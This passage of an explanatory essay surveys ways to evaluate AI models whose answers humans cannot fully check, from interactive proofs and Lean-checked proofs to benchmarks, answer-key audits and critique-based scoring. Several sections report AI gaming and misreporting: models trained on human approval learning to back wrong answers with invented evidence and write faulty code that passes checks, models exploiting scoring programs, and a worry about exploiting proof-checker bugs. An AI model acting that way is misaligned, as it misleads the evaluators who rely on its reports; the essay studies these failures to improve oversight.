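3. The verifier asks for the original formula with *x* set to 5. This is really 16*y* + 10, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 36. The prover needs 41, so it sends 21*y* + 10.
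4. The verifier picks a random *y*, say 3, and works out the original formula himself. He gets 58, but the prover's formula gives 73, so he rejects the claim.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so each lie has at most a 1 in 101 chance of going undetected because the verifier happened to pick the number where the lines cross. Adding the four values directly would have been quicker in this example, but with 100 variables there are about 10^30 values to add, while the verifier needs only 100 rounds. He also picks his numbers from a far larger range, which makes it very unlikely that a lie goes undetected.

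Logic can be translated into arithmetic of this sort, with "and" as multiplication and "not" as subtraction from one. The number of solutions to a timetabling puzzle then becomes a total. If that total is zero, a prover can convince the verifier that no timetable works, without the verifier having to try any.

All this assumes that someone has stated the question precisely enough to turn it into formulas. It also assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes and picks numbers at random, which people do badly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies the idea to a person questioning a language model. Its model allows for human error and for rounds that depend on each other, whereas earlier work by Zhang and Sedoc assumed an ideal verifier and independent rounds.

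A further assumption is that the prover can do enough computation. Arora and Barak point out that in many known protocols it has to do harder computations than answering the original question would take. A machine could therefore correctly determine that a puzzle has no solution but be unable to prove it this way, which would give the examiner a false negative. *How to Avoid Debate* uses a type of interactive proof that avoids this problem by limiting the computation an honest prover has to do.

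Interactive proofs also offer a way around Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether it always gives right answers. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed checking a program one answer at a time instead. Suppose a program reports that two graphs are not isomorphic. The checker picks one of the graphs at random, shuffles its labels at random, and runs the same program to identify which graph the copy matches. A program that is right about all graphs always passes. If the program was wrong about this pair, its chance of passing 20 rounds is at most about one in a million. A pass is therefore good evidence for this answer, but not for the program's other answers.

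A claim that a model has general intelligence covers many tasks, so an examiner would want guarantees about the model's behaviour as a whole. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) notes that most research on verifiable machine learning has instead focused on proving that somebody ran an evaluation's computations correctly. Such a proof is of limited use if the evaluator chose the data or the scoring rule to make the model look better.

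### Proofs that a computer checks

A *formal proof* is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that people could in theory do this by hand, but there are generally so many steps that computers do it instead. Mathematicians often write such proofs in a language called Lean. A small program, the *kernel*, accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules, and it can check this without any insight into why the proof works.

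On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis is a famous conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no version for people to read. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

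The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors and obtained the same file.
3. It proves the right statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem at the end of the proof with Mathlib's version and found that they were the same.
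4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel accepted it, as did several other checkers written in different programming languages.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT reports running a checker called con-leche, which went through nearly 1.5 million definitions, theorems and other declarations in just over three minutes on a computer running 64 processes at once. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which also found no errors. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, and six kernels accepted it.

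Using several proof checkers guards against a fault in any one of them. Joachim Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner had not seen one try this without being told to. His own checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof, based on set theory, that it never accepts a proof of a false statement.

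The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published hours before the certification, objected that nobody could reasonably claim to understand the proof, and that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that it was correct. The checks have answered the second objection as well as any long proof allows, since human referees also make mistakes. The first still has force, because people know that the proof is right but do not yet know why. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of AI models, but as of 22 November it still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

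The kernel's check does not show whose ability produced the proof. According to Torres, *Quanta Magazine* reported that experts guided Claude through months of work. The proof is evidence of what Alpöge and Claude could do together, much as some of Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 measured the model and its tools together.

### Proving the wrong thing

A checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody has to check that the statement means what people intended. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). According to Fermat's Last Theorem, *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean for all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. But zero is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false.

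That slip would do little harm, because nobody could prove the result. A slip that made the statement too easy would be worse, since the checker would accept a correct proof of something trivial. Buzzard also found that around 38 of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to settle a conjecture from 1960, but its code proved only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code in these cases covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

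An examiner can rely on a machine for the proof, but she still has to understand the statement being proved. This is easier for the Riemann hypothesis, because its formal statement takes one line, given Mathlib's definitions. The classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem that the company Axiom formalised with AI, needs about 5,600 lines of definitions for its statement. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most difficult of these definitions carefully.

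Nobody has a formal statement of general intelligence to give to a checker. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, argue that verifiers that are fully reliable and take few resources to run exist only in formal domains such as proofs, computer programs and the rules of games. For everything else, they propose comparing a system's claims with what later happens.

### How a novice can identify an expert

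In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can decide which of two people to trust when both claim to be experts and they disagree. The novice can listen to their arguments, count how many other experts agree with each, check their credentials, look for bias, or examine their track records.

Most of these have obvious weaknesses. A novice may not follow the arguments, and the more persuasive speaker may be better at debating without knowing more. The number of supporters matters little if they all repeat one guru's opinion without judging it. Several AI models could also agree because they were trained on similar data, not because each had judged the question independently.

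Goldman argued that novices can still check an expert's track record, because a claim that is beyond them at one time can be obvious to them at another. His example is the prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Somebody in 2001 who knew no astronomy could only guess whether this was true, but anyone in the street in Santa Fe on the day will be able to see. If an astronomer's earlier predictions of this kind have come true, a novice has good reason to think she knows something about astronomy, even if he cannot follow her calculations. Repairs can be checked in much the same way, since people who know nothing about engines can tell whether a mechanic has got the car to start.

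Most events cannot be predicted as confidently as eclipses, so examiners need a way to score probabilities. The *Brier score* is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they actually believe. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, while a forecast of 100% scores 0.30.

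The Forecasting Research Institute uses scores of this kind in ForecastBench, which asks people and language models about events that have not yet happened, so no model can have seen the answers in training. In October 2025 it reported a score of 0.081 for *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5. The best models had already overtaken the general public. Extrapolating the trend, the institute projected that models would catch up with superforecasters in about November 2026, with a margin of error of a year or more. A system from the British company Mantic finished eighth against hundreds of human forecasters in a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup, in summer 2025. Neither comparison included models released in 2026, so these results probably understate what AI forecasters can now do.

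If the examiner picks out the system with the best record afterwards, that record may be luck. If 1,000 systems each guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets all ten right. She should therefore choose the system before the events happen, or test the winner again on new questions. She should also ask whether the system could have influenced the outcome, since a machine that predicts a share price and then trades heavily in that share may have moved the price itself.

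The main drawback is the wait. An examiner in 2026 cannot use an eclipse in 2130, and she may have only weeks before a developer releases a new model.

### Winning without a judge

Contests give an answer much sooner. A chess referee has to know the rules and recognise checkmate, but does not have to understand why either player chose a move. A child could record the results of a match between two programs that would both easily beat the world champion.

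The physicist Arpad Elo devised a system that turns such results into ratings. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, her expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%, and 400 points gives 91%. After each game, players gain points if they scored more than expected and lose points if they scored less.

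Ratings can therefore extend well beyond the best human. Suppose a program scores 76% against the world champion, a second program scores 76% against the first, and so on for five programs. The last one is rated 1,000 points above the champion, without any person having to play it or judge its moves. The formula predicts that it would score 99.7% against the champion.

In 2018 researchers at DeepMind reported 1,000 games between Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, and AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess only by playing against itself. AlphaZero won 155, lost six and drew the rest, for a score of 57%, which corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo rating points. The result shows that AlphaZero was stronger in that match, but few people could have told by watching a single game.

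Elo's formula assumes that strength is a single quantity, so a player who beats a stronger opponent should also beat a weaker one. This assumption can be badly wrong. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, which plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, yet lost to human amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, later learned the program's strategy and beat a KataGo-based program in 14 games out of 15. KataGo's high rating accurately described its results against ordinary opponents, none of whom had found this weakness.

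A rating also doesn't show how the better player wins. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) tried to find out in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that separated the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games and examples of it helped a weaker version of the program choose better moves in new positions.

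Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve chess positions that illustrated these concepts. Next, they studied AlphaZero's moves for those positions, without any explanation in words, and tried new positions that used the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often than they had at the start. Four people are too few for a precise estimate, and practice may explain part of the improvement. But the study suggests that people can learn some of a superhuman system's abilities, as the ophthalmologists did with eye photographs.

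The study marked a grandmaster's move as correct if AlphaZero would have played it, so the scores measured agreement with AlphaZero. This standard was reasonable because AlphaZero had already won games, which was evidence of its skill that did not depend on its own evaluation of moves.

### Abilities nobody asks about

All of these methods require the examiner to be able to ask a question and learn the result. The colour-blind man tested his friend only because she told him the balls were different. If everyone were colour-blind, and a machine could see colour but had never mentioned it, nobody would have had a reason to test whether it could.

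An examiner can search for abilities without knowing which sense the machine might use. He could collect 100 pairs of objects that look identical to him, such as pebbles, sealed jars or sheets of metal, and play 20 rounds of the swapping game with each pair. If the machine only guessed, the chance of a perfect score on at least one pair would be about one in 10,000. A perfect score would reveal an ability he had not suspected, and he could then investigate how the two objects differ.

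This would work only if the machine understood the game and tried to win. Even then, it would find only an ability to tell apart the objects he had thought to collect.

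## Grading answers that no human can fully check

The colour-blind man can grade his friend's answers because he created the right answer himself, by swapping the balls or leaving them alone. Examiners can seldom create the right answer this way. An expert usually writes a question, works out the answer and compares it with the model's, so the grade is only as reliable as the expert's own answer. In some subjects the best models now make fewer mistakes than the people who set the questions.

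Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, call the resulting situation the *post-comprehension regime*. The usual kind of benchmark then stops measuring significant improvements in the best models, because at least one of four conditions holds:

1. People cannot reliably write questions that are hard enough.
2. There is no trustworthy answer key, because people cannot in practice verify even an answer that a model proposes.
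3. People cannot judge a complete answer.
4. People cannot tell how difficult a question is. If every model fails it, it may need a brilliant idea, or it may leave out a number that nobody could do without.

Answers can become too hard for humans to fully check in one subject long before another. FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, reportedly took research mathematicians months to write, yet Kelly and colleagues still found simple questions about pictures that leading models sometimes got wrong.

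These conditions can produce three failures. An exhausted test has no questions hard enough to tell the best models apart. A faulty answer key causes right answers to be marked wrong (false negatives), and a misled grader accepts wrong answers (false positives). Writing harder questions helps only with the first failure and tends to make the other two worse, since experts make more mistakes on harder questions and graders find the answers harder to follow.

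### Tests that run out of hard questions

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures them by the length of the tasks they can finish. METR mostly pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon means METR expects the model to succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two hours, though the model usually works much faster.

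The method depends on models failing some of the tasks. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks and 10% of four-hour tasks. A curve based on the logarithm of task time crosses 50% at two hours, well inside the range that METR tested. Suppose a better model succeeds at 97% of one-hour tasks and 85% of eight-hour tasks. The curve then crosses 50% at about 63 hours, far beyond the tasks it was fitted to. If the better model had succeeded at 90% of the eight-hour tasks instead, the horizon would be about 285 hours. With 31 tasks of that length, one or two more successes would raise the success rate from 85% to about 90%.

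METR's measurements have run into this problem. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within weeks, its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger collection as nearly used up. By then, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), the leading models could reliably do all but about a dozen of the tasks. The estimated time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but the newsletter Understanding AI gives the confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours.

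The choice of statistical method also starts to matter more. In March, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says that the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

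Much the same has happened in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks for models to break into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into its hardest network in every completed run. According to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026), the institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer". Perfect results show the minimum the models can do but not the maximum, and the success rates alone cannot show which model is better.

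In both cases, people could judge the results. They could tell, for example, whether a model had broken into the network. METR could write longer tasks, but it would have to pay professionals to do them. If a task takes a person a month, timing three people on it takes three months of skilled work, and the next model may finish the task anyway.

### Answer keys with mistakes in them

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished problems from experts in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, but specialists in neighbouring fields much longer. Each problem had a definite answer that was hard to guess. The examiners rewrote the questions to ask for numbers so that they would not need another language model to judge whether two formulas were equivalent.

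GPT-6 Astra, with web access and the ability to run code, solved 49 of the 50 problems for less than $3 each on average. The examiners had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had set those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. Astra's answer agreed with the corrected solution each time. The problem it failed asked for an equation to fit a given curve. The problem's author had started from the equation, the wording was a little loose, and no model solved it.

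As models improve, they should more often be right when they disagree with the answer key. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the key is wrong on 100 of them and a model is wrong on 20. If their mistakes are unrelated and they never give the same wrong answer, the model disagrees with the key on 118 questions and is right on 98 of those. It scores 88% although it answered 98% of the questions correctly, and even a perfect model would score only 90%. A weaker model that is wrong on half the questions disagrees with the key on 550 and is right on only 50 of those. An examiner used to weak models will have learned to trust the key in a disagreement, but that would be a mistake with a strong model.

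Chandra and colleagues' way of finding errors can also miss some, because examiners have a reason to recheck a solution only when the expert and Astra disagree. If both had made the same mistake, it would have counted as a success. Some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

The larger audits concern *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions written by specialists in many subjects. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The answer key gave oganesson, an artificial element of which people have made only a few atoms. Chemists expect it to be neither a gas nor especially unreactive.

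*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) then reviewed the whole set. Outside specialists examined each question, several models tried it eight times to see whether they could reproduce the answer, and in-house experts made the final decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged and revised 1,143, though some of those needed only a corrected explanation. They could not settle the remaining 689, more than a quarter of the exam, sometimes because the specialists disagreed or the question depended on unstated assumptions.

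One of the faulty questions was about a technique in which a "draft" language model suggests words and a "target" model accepts or rejects them. It asked what share of the suggestions the target would accept if both were the same model. The answer key gave less than 1, because computer chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. But the question was about the method itself, under which a model accepts all of its own suggestions, so the correct answer is exactly 1.

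The corrections raised every model's score:

| Model | Original exam | Revised exam |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% |

Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on the questions whose wording or answer the auditors had changed. The ranking of the models stayed the same, except that two models no longer tied. Faulty keys distorted the exam's measure of the models' ability much more than its ranking of them.

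The auditors work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and they used language models to find suspicious questions. This could favour answers that models agree on, though human experts made the final decisions. The auditors also found that a model's confidence can help find errors in the answer key. On the questions they revised, GPT-5.2 had often been sure of answers that the original key marked wrong. After the corrections, a standard measure of the gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 63 to 28.

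*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a simpler check. Researchers reviewed every multiple-choice question on which at most one model's answer matched the answer key. They found two wrong keys among the 25 such questions in a high-school statistics exam. This check would miss a wrong key that matched several models' answers. And when nobody can work out the answer independently, changing the key to match the models' answers would mean grading the models against their own output.

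### Graders who accept wrong answers

Examiners don't need an answer key if a grader can recognise a good answer. But models learn from what graders approve, and graders sometimes approve mistakes.

In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of training that rewards a model for answers people are likely to approve. The models answered questions about long texts and wrote short programs, and people had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. Training made the answers more convincing but no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions about texts and by 18 for the programs.

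The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the few checks people thought to run, though nobody had told them to mislead anyone. The models were weak by today's standards and the judges were short of time, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often current models mislead experts. But a system that learns from approval will still learn to make whatever mistakes its graders overlook.

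Replacing people with software does not solve the problem. In 2025 Ivo Petrov and colleagues asked language models to grade proofs from the US Mathematical Olympiad, and the models gave marks up to 20 times as high as expert human graders did. The same year, Yulai Zhao and colleagues found that some models used as graders would accept a reply that contained only a colon or a phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step".

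Ordinary scoring programs can also be too generous. METR looks for runs in which a model may have exploited the scoring program instead of doing the task, and has several people review any that look suspicious. In separate research, it found that AI agents did substantially worse when graders assessed their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

### Judging one error at a time

Marro and colleagues propose comparing models using *witnesses*, short pieces of evidence that an answer is wrong, which people can check without having to judge the complete answer. Suppose someone claims that *n*² + *n* + 41 is a prime number for every whole number *n*. The formula gives a prime for every *n* from 0 to 39, and a long argument for the claim might look impressive. But when *n* is 40, the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Someone who could not have found this counterexample can check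 it in a minute.

In Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, as Marro and colleagues call their method, the models write the questions and look for each other's errors:

1. Model A writes a question and its own answer to it.
2. Every other model looks for faults in the question and in A's answer. A single successful objection removes the question.
3. Model B answers the question. If it gives up, A wins.
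4. A either accepts B's answer, in which case B wins, or objects to something specific and supplies a witness. The two models can then argue about it for up to five turns each.
5. The other models vote on the objection. If they all agree, their verdict stands. If not, a person decides whether that one objection is sound.

Without the second step, A could win by asking impossible questions. A may also object that B's answer leaves out too much for anyone to check it in a reasonable time, and B loses if the judges agree. This gives some protection against impressive but empty answers. If an objection shows that the question is ambiguous or contradictory, the round does not count.

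In one sample case, the critic accepted two parts of an answer and objected only that the answer called a quantity the "trace norm" when it was the "Hilbert–Schmidt norm". A judge could settle that objection with a textbook, without checking the rest of the answer.

### Turning the results into scores

The chance that a model's answer survives depends on the model's strength, *β*, and the question's difficulty, *θ*:

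Pr(win) = *σ*(*β* − *θ*), where *σ*(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*))

If strength *β* is 1.5 and difficulty *θ* is 0.5, the difference is 1 and the chance of winning is 73%. Against a harder question with *θ* = 2.5, the difference is −1 and the chance falls to 27%. When strength equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The curve has the same shape as Elo's, with questions in place of opponents, and a difference of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

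A computer estimates the strengths and difficulties that best explain who won, so nobody has to decide in advance how hard a question is. It avoids extreme values that rest on only a few results. Each question's difficulty, *θ*, is the typical difficulty of its author's questions plus an adjustment for that question. If the author's questions typically have a difficulty of 2 and this one is half a point harder, *θ* is 2.5.

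The prediction depends only on the difference between *β* and *θ*, so adding the same number to every strength and every difficulty would not change it. Marro and colleagues deal with this by setting the average strength to zero. The scores therefore show how each model compares with the others in the test, not how able it is in absolute terms.

Success at writing questions is also hard to interpret. If B's answer stands, the question may have been easy, or A may have missed a mistake. The result is the same either way, so the method gives each author a single score for setting hard questions and spotting errors.

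### What the trial found

Marro and colleagues tried the method on mathematics with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote one question on each of 44 topics, 352 in all, and the other seven models tried to answer each one. Of the 2,464 pairs of question and answering model, 1,897 involved a question that had passed the second step. The leading models wrote a valid question on every topic within five attempts, but GPT-3.5 did so on only eight topics.

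People with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science spent about 90 hours judging objections. If those hours cover all 186 claims they judged, including those from preliminary rounds, they averaged about half an hour per claim.

The resulting ranking had correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with three standard mathematics tests, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. But the trial included four leading models and four much weaker ones, and a method that separated those two groups correctly, then ordered each group at random, would have an average correlation of about 0.76. The trial therefore shows that the method can tell strong models from weak ones, but gives much less evidence about whether it can separate the best from each other, which examiners need to do in the post-comprehension regime.

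A stronger result is that scores based on four-fifths of the questions correctly predicted 92% of the outcomes on the rest, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common outcome, so the scores evidently measure something stable.

Nobody can yet test the method on models whose errors are too hard for people to judge, so Marro and colleagues used weak models as stand-ins for people. They gave the disputed objections to each model, including GPT-3.5, and compared its verdicts with the human ones. Even the weak models mostly agreed with people about objections to the work of much stronger models. This is encouraging evidence that judging an error takes less ability than avoiding it.

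The final rankings also hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.98. This was almost guaranteed, because the judging models had disagreed about only 44 objections to answers, and changing who decided those could affect very few results. The human verdicts were not fully independent of AI, since the people could use language models to help them understand the problems.

### What surviving criticism proves

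The method works only where a critic can give specific, checkable evidence that a wrong answer is wrong. It suits mathematics and programming well, because one counterexample or failed test can be decisive. If a model recommends a change to the school curriculum, there may be no single sentence that a critic could show to be false, even if the policy would fail badly. Marro and colleagues accept that the method does not fit some subjects and warn against using it there.

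Even in mathematics, an answer can survive criticism and still be wrong. In the trial, Marro and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to compare pairs of answers to the same question, neither of which had been proved wrong, and found contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs. At least one answer in each of those pairs must have been wrong. The contradiction rate was 14% to 18% when GPT-3.5 had written one of the answers, and close to zero between leading models. But two leading models could make the same mistake, and their answers would then agree.

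The more reliably the critics find errors, the more an examiner can trust the answers that pass their review. Suppose that 10 of 100 answers are wrong. If the critics catch eight of them, two of the 92 remaining answers are wrong, but if they catch only two, eight of the remaining 98 are wrong. An examiner could estimate the critics' success rate by adding mistakes to correct answers and counting how many the critics find, although real mistakes may be subtler than the ones she thinks of.

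The method can also produce false negatives, because a correct answer loses if the judges decide that nobody could check it in a reasonable time. A machine with a correct but very long solution would have to make it checkable, as Alpöge and Claude did by writing their proof in Lean. The method measures the ability to give answers that others can examine, which is useful but may be much less than everything a model can do.

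A theorem gives some support to the idea of settling large disputes through small ones. Marro and colleagues report that Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras showed in 2024 that, for a broad class of problems, a judge with limited time can decide between two debaters even if he couldn't solve the problem himself. Their protocols are "doubly efficient" because the honest debater doesn't need an enormous amount of computation either.

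In such a debate, two debaters might disagree about the result of a calculation with a trillion steps. The judge asks both what the calculation looked like halfway through. If they agree, the mistake must be in the second half, and if they disagree, there must be one in the first. He repeats this with the disputed half, and after 40 rounds a single step is left, which he checks himself.

This works because one debater is right and the calculation consists of steps the judge can check. Critique-Resilient Benchmarking has no such guarantee, since the critic may miss the mistake. A judgement such as "this company will fail within five years" may not break down into checkable steps.

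### Experts who can only rule answers out

Specialists who cannot identify the correct answer to a question may still be able to rule out wrong ones. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives the example of a cardiologist who cannot diagnose a patient but is sure that the problem is not heart disease. The paper shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such judgements.

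Suppose each question has four possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. The examiner picks one of the four specialists at random and asks whether the correct answer lies in her field. If she says no, that rules out one option, and the examiner checks whether the model chose it. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time. Because there are three wrong options, on average a third of its wrong answers will be the option she ruled out. It therefore chooses the ruled-out option 10% of the time and avoids it 90% of the time.

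The examiner sees only the 90% and has to calculate the accuracy from it. With *K* options and an avoidance rate of *q*, the estimated accuracy is (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2), which here is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. For a model with this accuracy, she needs about 386 such rulings to get an estimate as precise as 100 complete answers would give.

In experiments that included medical and financial questions, Yin and colleagues found that they could evaluate language models accurately this way without complete answer keys. They also used the estimates to improve systems built from language models. But the method requires a list of options that includes the right one, and specialists who are reliable about their own fields. With four options, an error of one percentage point in the avoidance rate changes the estimate by three percentage points. The method also cannot give a model credit for a correct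 answer that nobody put on the list.

### Catching a model in a contradiction

An examiner can sometimes show that a model has made a mistake without help from an expert. In 2023 Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr tested whether models' answers follow rules that any correct set of answers must follow. One of the models was a chess program far stronger than any person. Some chess positions are equivalent when reflected, so a perfect player would evaluate both versions the same way. The program sometimes gave the two versions opposite evaluations, so at least one had to be wrong, though the researchers were not good enough at chess to tell which.

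The researchers found similar contradictions elsewhere. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would improve and then worsen over the years, but a record cannot get worse. A model that made legal decisions granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a serious crime to his criminal record.

Paleka and colleagues later applied the idea to forecasts. Suppose a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning the same election. A gambler could sell it a bet on each, at 60 pence for a payout of £1. He would collect £1.20 and pay out at most £1, so he would profit whoever won. The researchers found that forecasters with fewer contradictions of this kind tended to be more accurate. An examiner can therefore get some indication of a forecaster's quality before the events happen.

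However, consistency is only weak evidence of ability. A model can avoid this kind of contradiction without any information about elections by giving each candidate in a two-way race a 50% chance. The checks also detect only violations of rules that people already know.

### Questions that nobody has answered

Researchers can also test models on questions that people have tried and failed to answer. For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with about three million unanswered questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They kept those that were at least two years old and had attracted many readers and votes, used language models to remove vague or easy ones, and had people review what remained. The final 500 include problems in mathematics and computer science, and requests to identify a half-remembered science-fiction story.

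Unsolved questions have no answer key that could contain errors, and a correct answer is useful to the person who asked, but correct answers are hard to recognise. Nie and colleagues use language models to reject bad answers before human experts review the rest, because they found that models' ability to check answers improves faster than their ability to produce them. In August 2025, the best model's answers passed this screening on 15% of the questions, and a preliminary human review had confirmed that some of those answers were correct. Current models would probably do considerably better.

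Nie and colleagues needed hard questions with known answers to choose their screening method, and they used *Humanity's Last Exam*. Later audits cast doubt on many of those answers, so some screening results that were counted as errors may have been correct.

A question can also stay open because few people know enough to answer it. Those people may be the only ones who can confirm that a machine has answered it correctly.

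## Measures that do not use humans as the yardstick

When hardly anyone can check a machine's answers, an examiner might look for a measure that does not need human answers or scores. Some researchers have tried to define intelligence mathematically, so that one formula could rate a person, a dolphin or a machine that steers microbes. Others rate how demanding each task is, or test whether a system pursues goals.

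### Intelligence as a sum over environments

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In this framework, an *agent* receives observations and chooses actions, and an *environment* responds to each action with a new observation and a *reward*, a number that shows how well the agent is doing. Because the reward indicates success, nobody has to explain the task in words.

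One example is a game with two coins. The player guesses whether zero, one or two heads will come up, and keeps both coins if she is right. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so she should always guess one. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up 64% of the time, and an intelligent player will notice and change her guess to two.

An agent's score is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

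where:

- *π* is the agent and *μ* is an environment. The sum covers every environment whose behaviour a computer program can describe, including those that involve chance, as long as the total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. The program runs on a *reference machine*, an idealised general-purpose computer that somebody has to choose.
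- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program length halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests also rely on this principle. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor.

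The formula ranks some simple agents sensibly. The chess computer Deep Blue excels in one environment, but chess has little weight in the score because describing it takes a fairly long program. An agent that only records which actions have brought rewards in which situations scores higher, because it can use simple patterns in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter were less sure how people would rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, and they wondered whether some learning programs might score about as well as people.

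### Why nobody can compute the score

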